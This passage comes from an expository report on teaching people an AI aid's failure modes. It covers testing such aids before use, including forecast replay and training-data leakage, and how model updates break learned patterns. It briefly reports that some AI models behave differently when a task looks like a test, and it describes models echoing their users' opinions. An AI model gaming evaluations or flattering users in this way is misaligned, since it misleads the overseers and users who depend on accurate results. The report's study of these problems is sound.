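The failure more likely occurred because users had received poor descriptions. The 2023 method recovered known patterns only roughly, with its descriptions scoring between 2.4 and 3.3 out of 5 for how well they matched. A simpler method often did better, scoring as high as 4.5. It gave another language model all of the wrong answers and asked what they had in common. An organization with a log of errors could try the simpler method first, then check each proposed pattern on new cases before teaching it.

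### Knowing about an error and being able to fix it

The 2023 experiment also measured how many questions people answered correctly with the AI's help, but this score may not reflect what they learned. As in the 100-case example, a user who knows where the AI fails gains from overriding it only if her own answers are better there. If they aren't, she needs another way to check, such as a textbook or a colleague.

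Stringham and colleagues therefore asked 20 people only whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions. Participants then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them became better at predicting when the model would fail. The average gain was large, but it varied enormously by subject:

| Subject | Correct predictions before teaching | Correct predictions after teaching |
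|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Participants' predictions improved most where a description named the subject. In the subjects where they got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions that fit poorly. Guessing between two options would score about 50%, so the scores of 8% and 12% probably mean that the teaching had replaced people's rough hunches with a false rule. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County made a similar mistake when they applied a correct pattern too broadly. Good training would include cases that resemble a failure mode but fall outside it, so that users also learn where a rule stops applying.

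No comparison group answered the questions twice without teaching, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about them again. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and those without graduate training in computer science gained more. Stringham and colleagues first tried recruiting online, but many pilot participants gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task. An employer may have a similar problem with a compulsory online course.

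### More suspicious, or better at catching errors?

A course on an AI system's weaknesses can make people distrust it without helping them find its mistakes. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people learned how language models work by playing the role of a model in training, while 133 others formed a comparison group. The first group rated their own understanding of AI higher. But trust in AI fell by almost the same amount in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 in the first and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the second. Both groups had seen a discussion of AI's limitations, and that alone may have lowered their trust. A drop in trust after a course is therefore poor evidence that people have learned a failure mode.

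Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring separately whether people suspect an answer, whether they check it, and whether they still act on it. One of these can change without the others. In one of the experiments they reviewed, interventions that drew attention to sources made people more skeptical of AI in general, but people were still influenced as much as before by specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation. Citations worked better in other experiments, probably because they made checking easier. This suggests that training should both describe the error and include practice with a quick check, such as looking up a cited court case.

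Stringham and colleagues' averages by subject can't show whether participants had simply come to expect more failures everywhere. Scoring the predictions separately for the model's right and wrong answers, as studies of calibrated reliance do, would show whether they had.

Training can also prevent some errors with a conversational AI. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied language models' tendency to agree with their users. Sixty people ranked items in survival problems, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Mistakes in their own rankings carried over into the AI's advice, which made both the advice and their final answers worse. Participants then took either general training in writing prompts or training focused on the AI's tendency to agree. The training improved the advice because the AI copied fewer of their wrong rankings,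 but it did not eliminate the problem.

An AI's tendency to echo its user's opinion differs from the failures of cruise control because the user helps to cause it. An analyst who asks an AI to assess a company before revealing her own opinion may get a more independent answer, which would spare her from having to detect the error later. This habit may be easier to keep than constant vigilance because the procedure is the same every time.

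### How long do the effects last?

Most of these experiments tested people soon after training:

| Training | Time until the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staged missed alarms | Same day | Most people caught the next fault without an alarm |
| Descriptions of a language model's strengths and weaknesses | Same session | 18 of 20 people predicted its failures better |
| A school workshop on using AI | Two days | Students managed their use of a language model better |
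| Staged missed or misdiagnosed faults | One week | Differences in trust disappeared during a three-hour test |
| Descriptions of cruise control's limits | Up to six weeks | People kept what their drives confirmed and began to forget the rest |

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a school workshop that seems to have helped students notice missing information, judge the model's answers and decide whether to ask a follow-up question. But the researchers compared whole classes instead of assigning individual students at random, and they recommend further work on whether the lessons last and carry over to new tasks.

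The results for cruise control are more informative because people kept using the system between tests. That use reinforced some of what they had learned in training and weakened the rest. In Beggiato's related experiment on real roads, drivers read the relevant parts of the owner's manual before they started but still tended to forget limits they never encountered. He recommends periodic reminders, perhaps on the car's display, but did not test how often drivers would need them.

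All of these delays are short compared with the wait for a rare failure. Each of the 50 analysts, for example, would meet a misread table only about once a year. If training wears off within two months, most of these failures would happen after its effect is gone.

### What would refresher training have to achieve?

How often people need a refresher depends on how quickly they lose the benefit of the last one. Suppose that just after an exercise, analysts catch 80% of failures of the kind they rehearsed, and that without any exercise they catch 20%. These are close to the figures for missed alarms in Bahner and colleagues' experiment. Suppose also that the extra 60 percentage points shrink by half every *h* weeks. If a failure is equally likely at any time and analysts repeat the exercise every *T* weeks, the average share they catch is

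20% + 60% × (1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*)) / (0.693 × *T*/*h*).

For three invented rates of forgetting, this gives:

| Time between exercises | Benefit halves every week | Benefit halves every 4 weeks | Benefit halves every 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 63% | 75% | 79% |
| 4 weeks | 40% | 63% | 77% |
| 13 weeks | 27% | 44% | 71% |
| 52 weeks | 22% | 27% | 52% |

An organization can't choose a sensible training schedule without some idea of how quickly people forget. An annual course would be nearly useless if the benefit halves every week or month, but would preserve about half the benefit if people forget slowly. Monthly exercises would then catch few failures that quarterly ones miss.

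An employer could estimate this by staging a failure for some people soon after training and for others several months later. To have a good chance of distinguishing an 80% catch rate from a 50% one, the employer would need nearly 40 people in each group. The 50 analysts would be too few, so several companies might have to combine their data. Each person also provides only one clean measurement, because being fooled by a staged failure is itself a refresher.

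These tests would have to be unannounced, since people check more carefully when they know someone is testing them. The organization would also need to remove the staged error before anyone acted on it. It should record how long people spend checking ordinary outputs as well. If a refresher doubles that time for every kind of case, people may have caught the staged error only because they became more suspicious of every output.

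An employer can repeat some lessons less often than others. In the analysts' log described earlier, five common types of failure accounted for 48 of the 60 errors in 1,500 uses. An analyst who used the tool ten times a week would meet each of these types about once every 16 weeks on average, so her ordinary work would provide some reminders if she recognized the errors. She would meet each of the other nine types only about once every two years.

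Rehearsing each of those nine types every quarter would take 36 exercises a year, or six hours if each lasted ten minutes. If that is too much, the employer could rehearse only the types that would do the most harm and rely on automatic checks or a second reader for the rest.

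## How much can testing an AI reasoning aid before use replace?

Training can cover only the failures that someone has already found. A new AI reasoning aid comes without a log of its errors, but an organization can start one by testing the aid before anyone relies on it. For short-range forecasts, testing can replace years of waiting for outcomes. It replaces much less where nobody can establish the right answer. Most tests also don't show what staff will do with the aid's output.

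Each of the main methods stands in for a different part of experience:

| Method | What it replaces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on past cases | Waiting for outcomes | Whether today's cases resemble past ones |
| Silent running on live cases | The first months of real use, without the risk | How staff will respond to the output |
| Sorting results by type of question | Noticing a pattern across many cases | Types that nobody thought to compare |
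| Deliberate search for failures | Meeting a rare failure by chance | How often the failure occurs in normal work |

### Years of outcomes in one batch

To replay a forecast, a tester takes a question whose answer is now known and picks a date before anyone knew it. The tester gives the aid the question and only the documents that existed on that date, then records the aid's probability. After many questions, the tester checks how often the events the aid rated 80% likely came true.

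Suppose an organization makes 12 major decisions a year, each based on a forecast that the aid puts at 80%. Its managers want to know whether these forecasts come true 80% of the time or only 70%. The number of resolved forecasts they need is

*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 137.

Suppose an aid gives 80% confidence to forecasts that come true only 70% of the time. Managers would need 137 outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the problem while keeping the chance of wrongly faulting an accurate aid at 5%. At 12 decisions a year, collecting them would take more than 11 years. Running the aid on past decisions with known outcomes could supply all 137 in one batch.

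The tester will usually need more than 137 questions, because only forecasts near 80% count. If one forecast in ten is near 80%, the tester needs about 1,370 questions. Detecting a smaller error takes more forecasts, and telling 80% from 75% takes 528. The calculation also assumes that the outcomes are independent. If all 137 questions depend on the same election, they contain far less information than 137 unrelated ones.

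### When the aid already knows the answer

A replay can't show how well an aid predicts if the aid was trained on text that reveals the outcome. Language models learn from text written up to a training cutoff, so asking one about an election before that date tests its memory. Telling the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain day only partly solves this. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on about 470 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The models did much better on questions that had resolved before their cutoffs than on later ones, and telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48% of this gap.

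Some of the remaining gap may arise because a model's general knowledge also goes out of date after its cutoff. But Li and colleagues found a more direct sign of leaked knowledge in questions from the last quarter of 2024. They compared models by Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data extended to around the end of that quarter, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September, scored 0.204. On later questions that neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring 0.21 against 0.23. An organization that chose between them by testing them on the late-2024 questions would have picked DeepSeek-V3.2, the slightly worse forecaster on the later ones.

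Even a faint memory can inflate a score considerably. Suppose a model without leaked knowledge would give 60% to an event that later happened, for a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16. If a vague memory moves it halfway to the truth, it gives 80%, and the error falls to 0.2² = 0.04. Half a memory has brought three-quarters of the benefit of a perfect one. In general, a leak that moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way removes this share of the error:

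1 − (1 − *w*)².

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) derives this formula and concludes that leaks inflate scores most on widely reported events that surprised forecasters. An organization would most want an accurate test on those events.

Testers often look for leaks by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can mislead. They gave five leading models only questions that had resolved after their cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the older questions, as if they had remembered the answers. This was probably because the models legitimately knew more about events close to their cutoffs. Comparing the model with a similar one whose cutoff precedes all the questions works better, provided that the two models' knowledge becomes outdated in the same way. A test with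 a small sample can also miss a real leak. The main test in *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) used 150 economic forecasts and could reliably detect an advantage only if it reduced forecast error by at least about 9% to 13%, which is more than any reduction the study estimated.

A model can recognize what period material comes from even after the dates are removed. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026), researchers showed a model undated economic snapshots from 147 months and asked it to date each one. It named the exact month in 81% of its answers. In two further tests, they found that their forecasting system was not drawing on this knowledge, so a model can recognize a period without using what it remembers about it.

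The tester can also give the answer away by choosing the wrong questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A tester replaying that question in 2025 could include it only because she had already died. Had she still been alive, the answer would not have been known until 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and 10% in another gave away their answers in a similar way. Search engines can also reveal later events, even when limited to earlier pages. When they searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, they got results about American politics, which the date became associated with only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

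The safest replay uses questions that resolved at least a few months after the model's training cutoff, because stated cutoffs are unreliable. It includes only questions whose answers would be known by the test date however they turned out, and it draws documents from an archive with trustworthy dates. Few questions meet these conditions when the model is recent. If the cutoff was six months ago, there are at most six months of outcomes to test against, so an organization can replay its short-range forecasts but not its five-year ones.

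Researchers have tried to keep later events out of a model's training by using only old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions families of models with yearly training cutoffs from 2000 to 2024. A tester could ask the 2010 model about 2020. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy of such models as a conservative lower bound. But the organization plans to use a different model, which may make different errors. Old text can also be contaminated with newer material. One model supposedly trained only on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produced the phrase "Digitized by Google."

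### Silent running on live cases

Silent running avoids leaked outcomes because the aid produces its outputs before anyone knows the outcomes. The organization feeds the aid live cases as they arrive, timestamps and stores each output, and hides it from the people deciding the cases. It scores the stored outputs once the outcomes are known.

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes how Great Ormond Street Hospital in London tested a model for six months in 2024 that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay. The model made a prediction for each of 1,052 admissions. Clinicians could not see the predictions, so they could not change a child's care in response and alter the outcome the researchers were trying to measure.

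Live cases can also expose problems that don't appear in past records. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that live cases reflect the real mix of patients and working conditions, which older data may not. Allegheny County's tool had faulty live queries, which a replay on correct historical records would have missed. A silent run that stored the tool's inputs could have revealed the fault within weeks, if someone had compared those inputs with the county's records.

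Silent running doesn't make outcomes arrive sooner. The organization with 12 decisions a year would still need 11 years, unless it also gave the aid many short-range questions whose answers the organization didn't need. Public forecasting contests, in which AI systems submit forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, offer a similar test on a larger scale.

Live contests have shown why replay results need confirming. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review written in May, found that live contests had not reliably reproduced several replay-based claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters. It also names systems that did well live after their developers had used replay with a strict cutoff, so a careful replay is still useful.

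AI systems have since caught up in live contests as well. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from people with exceptional forecasting records, known as superforecasters. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on newer questions. Metaculus compares AI systems and professionals on the same current questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professionals beat the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is well within the range of chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

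### The same aid on different questions

An aid that matches superforecasters on average can still fail badly on one kind of question. A tester can check for this by labeling each question before seeing the results, for example by subject, time range and how unusual the event would be, and then scoring each group separately.

Rare events are the hardest group to score because so few happen. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, got around this by using simulated worlds. They ran a city simulator, a strategy game and an epidemic model up to a certain point and wrote a report on the state of each world. Then they asked 24 AI models what would happen next. They reran each world about 1,000 times from the same point with different random events, so they knew roughly how likely each outcome was. Some of the models' errors were remarkably consistent:

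| Type of question | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Rare events in the city, with an average probability of 1.5% | Models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30% |
| Rare events in the strategy game, with an average probability of 2% | Models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34% |
| Quantities 150 turns ahead in the game | Outcomes exceeded a limit that they should exceed at most 25% of the time in 55.8% of cases |
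| Changing a forecast after learning a relevant fact | Models usually moved it in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount |

The third of these errors also appeared in real data. When Lee and colleagues gave 28 models records of American measles seasons that began between 1928 and 1962, the actual number of cases 20 weeks ahead exceeded the same kind of limit 82.3% of the time. A user who knows this can doubt the upper end of a long-range estimate and still rely on the aid for other questions.

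An organization shouldn't copy these results directly into its own log. The models received only a written report, not the full state of the simulated world, so some errors may have been unavoidable. The researchers also requested the lowest available reasoning level where they could choose one, and an aid that reasons for longer might do better. The results can still help a tester decide what to look for.

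A forecasting aid's accuracy can also depend on the subject. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, during the year. AI had solved one by November. One surprise is weak evidence, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated its pace throughout. A technology company could therefore get excellent average results from a forecasting aid but poor ones on the subject it cares about most.

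Sorting results into too many types creates false patterns. If a tester compares 20 types of question at the usual 5% threshold, about one will look faulty by chance even if the aid is equally good at all of them. The tester therefore needs new questions to retest any type that looks faulty, and enough of them, because the 137-forecast calculation applies to each type separately.

### Looking for failures on purpose

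A tester who suspects the cause of a one-in-500 failure can look for it directly instead of waiting about 1,500 uses to meet it. To check whether an aid misreads tables whose units change partway down, she can take 50 ordinary tables, change the units partway down each, and compare the aid's reading of both versions. She knows the right answers because she made the changes herself. If the aid makes errors on the altered tables, she can vary their length, language or layout to find which condition causes the errors.

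Another AI system can do much of this work. It can write thousands of altered cases, run them, group the errors by what they have in common, and search existing logs. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the maker of one leading forecasting system uses an AI agent to review its biggest misses each month. In a 2025 survey, 66% of winning developers reviewed their systems' forecasts by hand. Some found that their systems had mixed up units or dates, and one system had lost 80 points on a single question because of a unit error.

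Some tests work even when nobody knows the right answer. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes "flip tests", which change a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. A tester could submit the same business plan twice, saying once that she likes it and once that she doesn't. If the aid's rating changes with her opinion, at least one of the ratings is wrong, even if nobody knows the plan's worth. But an aid could pass by giving the same bad answer both times.

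If an aid fails on half of the altered tables in testing, the organization still needs a sample of ordinary reports to find out how often such tables occur. An AI system can also overlook errors it would make itself, especially if it learned from similar data. People should check some of the cases it passes as well as the ones it flags.

### Which kinds of reasoning can anyone check?

All of these methods depend on being able to recognize a wrong answer. How easily a tester can do that varies widely between the tasks people give AI reasoning aids, from the easiest to check to the hardest:

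| Task | What a tester can compare the answer with | How much experience testing can replace |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range forecasts | The outcome, within days or months | Most of it, on questions like the ones tested |
| Factual claims | Documents, data or an expert's judgment | Much of it, where good sources exist |
| Long-range forecasts | The outcome, after years or decades | Some of it, through simulations and old-text models |
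| Strategic advice | The result of the option chosen, but not of the others | The facts and short-range forecasts that the advice relies on |
| Conceptual argument | Other people's judgment | Very little |

Factual claims are harder to test than short-range forecasts because checking them takes more human judgment. A computer can score 1,000 forecasts once the outcomes are known, but a person has to decide whether a summary is misleading or whether a source only partly supports a claim.

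Long-range forecasts have clear answers, but these come too late for testing a tool before use. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced a public dashboard on which AI models estimate the chance of catastrophes. It justifies using the models partly by their accuracy on ForecastBench, where questions resolve much sooner. In the institute's simulated worlds, however, every model overestimated the probability of rare events on average. If the same bias affects the dashboard and its makers haven't corrected for it, the estimates will be too high, and nobody will be able to check this directly for many years.

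Strategic advice usually rests on conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to sales if a company cuts its prices. If the company doesn't cut them, nobody can check the forecast. Alexander reports that in tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts still considered them worse than the best human forecasters. In a simulation, a tester can run the same world with and without the change. *ForecastBench-Sim* did this with a vaccination campaign in an epidemic model, and more capable AI models tended to forecast the campaign's effects better. A price cut in a real market is harder to simulate, so this kind of test can only partly replace repeated use.

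Conceptual arguments address questions such as what makes a policy fair or whether a definition is useful. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) uses this kind of work as its hardest case, because people may be unable to tell whether an explanation clarifies something or merely feels satisfying. If developers train an aid on these reactions, it may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. A test in which users rate the aid's arguments has the same weakness, because a convincing argument with a hidden flaw would score well.

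Forethought recommends research on what could anchor such tools to the truth, along with ways for outsiders to audit them. In online replies to *AI for AI for Epistemics*, one reader objected that people couldn't justify high confidence in an AI's philosophical conclusions without understanding what makes philosophical reasoning good. The author answered that partial measures could still reduce the risk, and that solving the philosophical problem might not be enough if people didn't care about reasoning well. The reader replied that people running AI companies might mistake partial measures for a solution unless the article stated the remaining risk.

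The two largely agree about testing, because neither proposes a test to show that an AI's conceptual arguments can be trusted. Until someone finds one, an organization can follow the reader's advice by marking which parts of an aid's work it has tested. A report recommending a new factory might give the aid's test record on cost estimates and six-month forecasts, and note that nobody has been able to test the aid's reasoning about long-term strategy.

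### Why a good test result may not carry over

Testers tend to choose questions that are easy to score. Paleka and colleagues note that forecasting websites favor subjects that interest competitive forecasters. Test questions written from news reports after the event can include ones nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit in early November 2024.

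Test questions can also come with information that an organization's own questions lack. On some ForecastBench questions, the forecaster receives the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, and can score well by staying close to it. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters in August 2026 and found none that reliably beat the price it was given. A company asking whether its main supplier will deliver on time has no market price to copy, so it should include its own past questions in any test.

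Fluent but wrong reasoning is also a problem because the people who grade the test may miss the same errors that users will miss. Reading the aid's reasoning more closely does not always reveal these errors. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes breaking a forecast's stated reasons into separate claims and checking when each became known, which should catch explicit uses of later knowledge. But in the experiments by Li and colleagues, 98.8% of explanations from the models trained most heavily in reasoning made no visible reference to later events, and these models still had a larger gap between old and new questions than the other models.

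A tester can estimate how many errors the graders miss by planting some among the answers. If the graders catch 12 of 20 planted errors, they are probably missing about 40% of errors of that kind. If they also find 30 real errors, the true number is likely to be nearer 50. This estimate is too low if the real errors are subtler than the planted ones.

Users also help produce an aid's errors, as they did in the experiment with survival problems. A test that asks neutral, well-written questions would not reveal this. Testers can collect the hurried and leading questions that staff really ask, but even silent running is poorly suited to testing conversations. A readmission score needs only the patient's file, whereas an AI assistant's third answer depends on how the user responded to the first two, and a silent run has no user to respond.

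Some AI models also behave differently when a task looks like a test, so they may perform better in testing than in actual use.

### Knowing the tool is not knowing the team

Suppose a replay shows that an aid is wrong in ten of 100 cases. Three offices using that aid on those cases could still make different numbers of correct decisions, depending on how staff respond to its output. In the first office, staff catch eight of the errors and accept every correct output, so they make 98 correct decisions. In the second, staff accept everything and make 90. In the third, staff catch eight errors but also reject 12 correct outputs, so they make only 86.

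Medical researchers therefore recommend testing the model and clinicians' use of it separately. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends first running a model silently to find where it errs, then showing clinicians its output to study when they follow or override it. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* adds that these later studies should compare clinicians working with and without the AI, measuring how long they take and which serious errors they make.

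An organization can reuse its replay for this purpose. Staff first decide a set of past cases alone, then see the aid's output and decide again. The replay has shown where the aid fails, so the organization can include enough of those cases to see whether staff check them more than others. Cases from another office work better, because staff may remember how some of their own ended, just as a language model can. The exercise can also show whether teaching people the test results has helped.

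A short exercise captures only people's early reactions. Neither testing Pilot Assist alone nor watching drivers use it for an afternoon could have shown that two of the three groups of drivers would grow more distracted over a month.

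## Do the lessons survive when the tool is updated?

An update can fix errors that users have learned to catch and add new ones in cases they have learned to accept without checking. What people know about a tool's particular failure modes can therefore go out of date within a day. The routines they used to find those failures are more likely to remain useful.

### How a more accurate tool can lead to worse decisions

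In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who uses a model that predicts hospital readmissions and is right 95% of the time. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is right 98% of the time but errs on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new errors, so she may trust the model and make wrong decisions about these patients.

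The 100-case example shows how much this can cost. The tool made ten errors, all among 20 cases of one recognizable type. Suppose an update leaves only five errors, but all of them are among the other 80 cases. At the rates in the assembly-line experiment (4 cents for accepting a right answer, a loss of 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and nothing for checking), two users would earn:

| | Before the update | After the update |
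|---|---|---|
| Tool's accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| User who accepts everything | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| User who checks only the 20 cases of the known type | $3.20 | $2.20 |

The update helps the user who had learned nothing about the tool's errors, but it leaves the user who had learned their pattern a dollar worse off. She now checks 20 cases that no longer need checking and accepts all five of the updated tool's errors. Until she learns the new pattern, she would do better to ignore what she learned about the old version.

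Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of an update on their simulated assembly line. Workers judged 150 objects, and halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group, the AI kept failing on the same type of object, such as blue squares. For another, it now failed only on part of that type, such as small blue squares, so the workers' old rule for when to distrust it was still safe. For a third group, the update introduced errors on objects the AI had previously judged correctly. This third group scored lower than people whose AI had stayed at 80%, while workers whose old rule remained safe after the update scored higher. The second and third groups both had to learn a description of the AI's errors with three features instead of two, so complexity alone can't explain the difference.

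The workers' scores fell after the incompatible update, then leveled off as they learned the new pattern. They saw the result of each decision immediately, so they recovered about as quickly as anyone could expect. A user who waits months for outcomes could keep applying the old rule for most of that time.

To measure the problem, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

compatibility score = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

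In the 100-case example, the score is 85/90, or 94%, but all five new errors are in cases the experienced user never checks. The researchers also define a stricter standard, which an update meets only if the new version is right in every case where the old version was right and the user trusted it. Developers will struggle to apply this standard to a tool with thousands of users who each trust it in different cases.

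Ordinary training does little to keep updates compatible. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 records to predict repeat offending, unpaid loans or deaths in hospital, then trained new ones on 5,000 records. Every new model was better overall, but compatibility scores ranged from only 40% to 76%. Most updates would involve a smaller increase in data. They also found that penalizing new errors during training made updates more compatible and, up to a point, sacrificed little accuracy. Customers can't retrain a supplier's model, but they can ask the supplier for the compatibility score.

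### How much do language models change between versions?

Newer studies have found the same problem in language models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small models whose developers publish them for anyone to run. They made 30 comparisons, using five updates and six tests. Accuracy rose in 29 of them, but every update also broke some answers that had been right:

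| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics | +3.1 points | 2.6% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | Harder mathematics | +19.6 points | 6.1% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Harder mathematics | +23.6 points | 20.0% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | Multiple-choice questions | +14.2 points | 24.7% |
| Mistral 0.2 to Mistral 0.3 | Harder mathematics | +1.8 points | 55.2% |

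An update's gain in average accuracy is a poor predictor of how many correct answers become wrong. But these models are small, and the newest dates from April 2025. Weak models are often right by luck, and an update can make those lucky answers wrong without making the model any worse. Stronger models may lose a smaller share of their correct answers.

More recent models still differ considerably from one version to the next. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked language models to grade how relevant passages were to search queries, from 0 to 3. They gave each version the same instructions and compared its grades with human ones. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, 2.3% of judgments went from right to wrong, compared with 28.0% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini. The researchers describe these figures as shares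 of the older version's correct judgments, but they fit the reported accuracy only as shares of all judgments. GPT-5 Mini therefore misjudged about half of the cases that GPT-4o Mini had judged correctly.

The effect of an update also depended on the instructions. In a second set-up, the models rated how well each passage answered a list of questions, and those ratings determined the grade. GPT-5 Mini was more accurate than GPT-4o Mini in this set-up, and only 11.5% of judgments went from right to wrong. An organization therefore can't rely on someone else's comparison of two versions unless it uses the tool in the same way.

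Some of the new errors formed patterns that a user could learn. With the simpler instructions, newer Gemini versions fixated on a single detail of the passage in 31% of their wrong judgments. With the longer instructions, they gave a grade that contradicted their own reasoning in 18% of their wrong judgments. However, the errors were classified by Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the versions in the comparison, and people checked only 50 of its classifications.

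Users have little time to learn such patterns between updates. Google released Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash within three and a half months between May and September 2026. The later updates changed fewer judgments, so updates can be frequent without all being disruptive.

Switching to a different model can change the failure rate much more. On one of the two sets of queries, with the simpler instructions, Gemini 3.8 Flash disagreed with the human grade 53% of the time and GPT-5.4 Mini 65%, usually by one grade. The smaller model in each family did better, with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite at 46% and GPT-5.4 Nano at 49%.

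### Do users notice?

Users often don't know that a tool has changed. *What Lies Beneath?* describes an online experiment and a diary study with people who used face recognition to identify historical photographs. Participants had trouble noticing when the underlying model changed, and they formed conflicting theories about how it behaved. An office could end up with several sets of rules for the same tool, some left over from a version it no longer uses.

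People also tend to assume that an update is an improvement. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had participants correct the moves of an AI playing a simple game, in which it collected colored balls and avoided lava. After each of five rounds, the AI changed its strategy to match their corrections, which could make it better or worse. Participants who saw the old and new strategies side by side, on a game board where the two strategies' scores differed most, were better at judging whether the update had helped, especially when it had done harm. Because the participants had shaped these updates themselves, they may have been more inclined to approve of them than users of a commercial tool would be.

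An organization could show staff the cases in which the new version's output differs most from the old one's. It should also give them the overall results, because those cases may not be typical.

Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, found that when an update changed an AI's explanations, people's trust and satisfaction could change, but their tendency to adopt its recommendations did not. Asking staff how they feel about an update therefore won't show whether they use the tool differently.

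An automatic test can detect a change that nobody announced. When Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash model three times on the same cases, its accuracy barely varied (the standard deviation was below 0.1 percentage points). If an organization reran a fixed set of cases every week, a larger shift in accuracy would suggest that the supplier had changed the tool.

### Demand planners and a new forecasting system

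The largest study of such a change in a workplace involves demand planners, who forecast how much of each product a company will sell. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer as it moved from a traditional forecasting model to an AI system. Planners generally lowered forecasts that were too high and raised those that were too low. As the algorithm improved, planners made smaller adjustments.

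So people can recognize that a tool is getting better, at least in a job where they soon learn from sales how accurate each forecast was. But in the journal paper on the same research, McKinley, Brau and Aloysius report that people reacted more strongly to poor performance when the forecasts came from AI, both in the retailer's data and in two laboratory experiments. Planners at the retailer also adjusted AI forecasts more overall, whereas in the laboratory, calling an algorithm AI made no significant difference by itself. The retailer's planners were getting used to a new system as well as a new label, and either could explain the larger adjustments.

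The size of an adjustment mainly measures how much planners rely on the tool in general. It doesn't show whether they had learned which products the AI got wrong. Researchers might be able to find out from the retailer's data by looking at products that the old model forecast badly and the AI forecasts well. If planners kept making large changes to the AI's forecasts for those products, they would be applying lessons they had learned from the old model.

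A retailer rarely replaces its forecasting system, so its planners have time to adjust. Kahr and colleagues interviewed logistics experts whose system changed often, and the experts said the changes disrupted their trust in it.

### A new version every 12 weeks

Suppose the 50 analysts use an AI reasoning aid whose supplier releases a new version every 12 weeks, and each version has its own failure mode that occurs once in 500 uses. Together, the analysts use the aid 500 times a week, so the failure happens about once a week. If they recognize one failure in five and report every one they recognize, the organization discovers the failure mode at a rate of 0.2 a week. If they report only one in five of the failures they recognize, the rate is 0.04 a week.

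With a discovery rate of λ a week, the chance that the organization knows about the failure *t* weeks after the release is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Averaging this over a version's life of *T* weeks gives

share of the version's life during which the failure is known = 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*).

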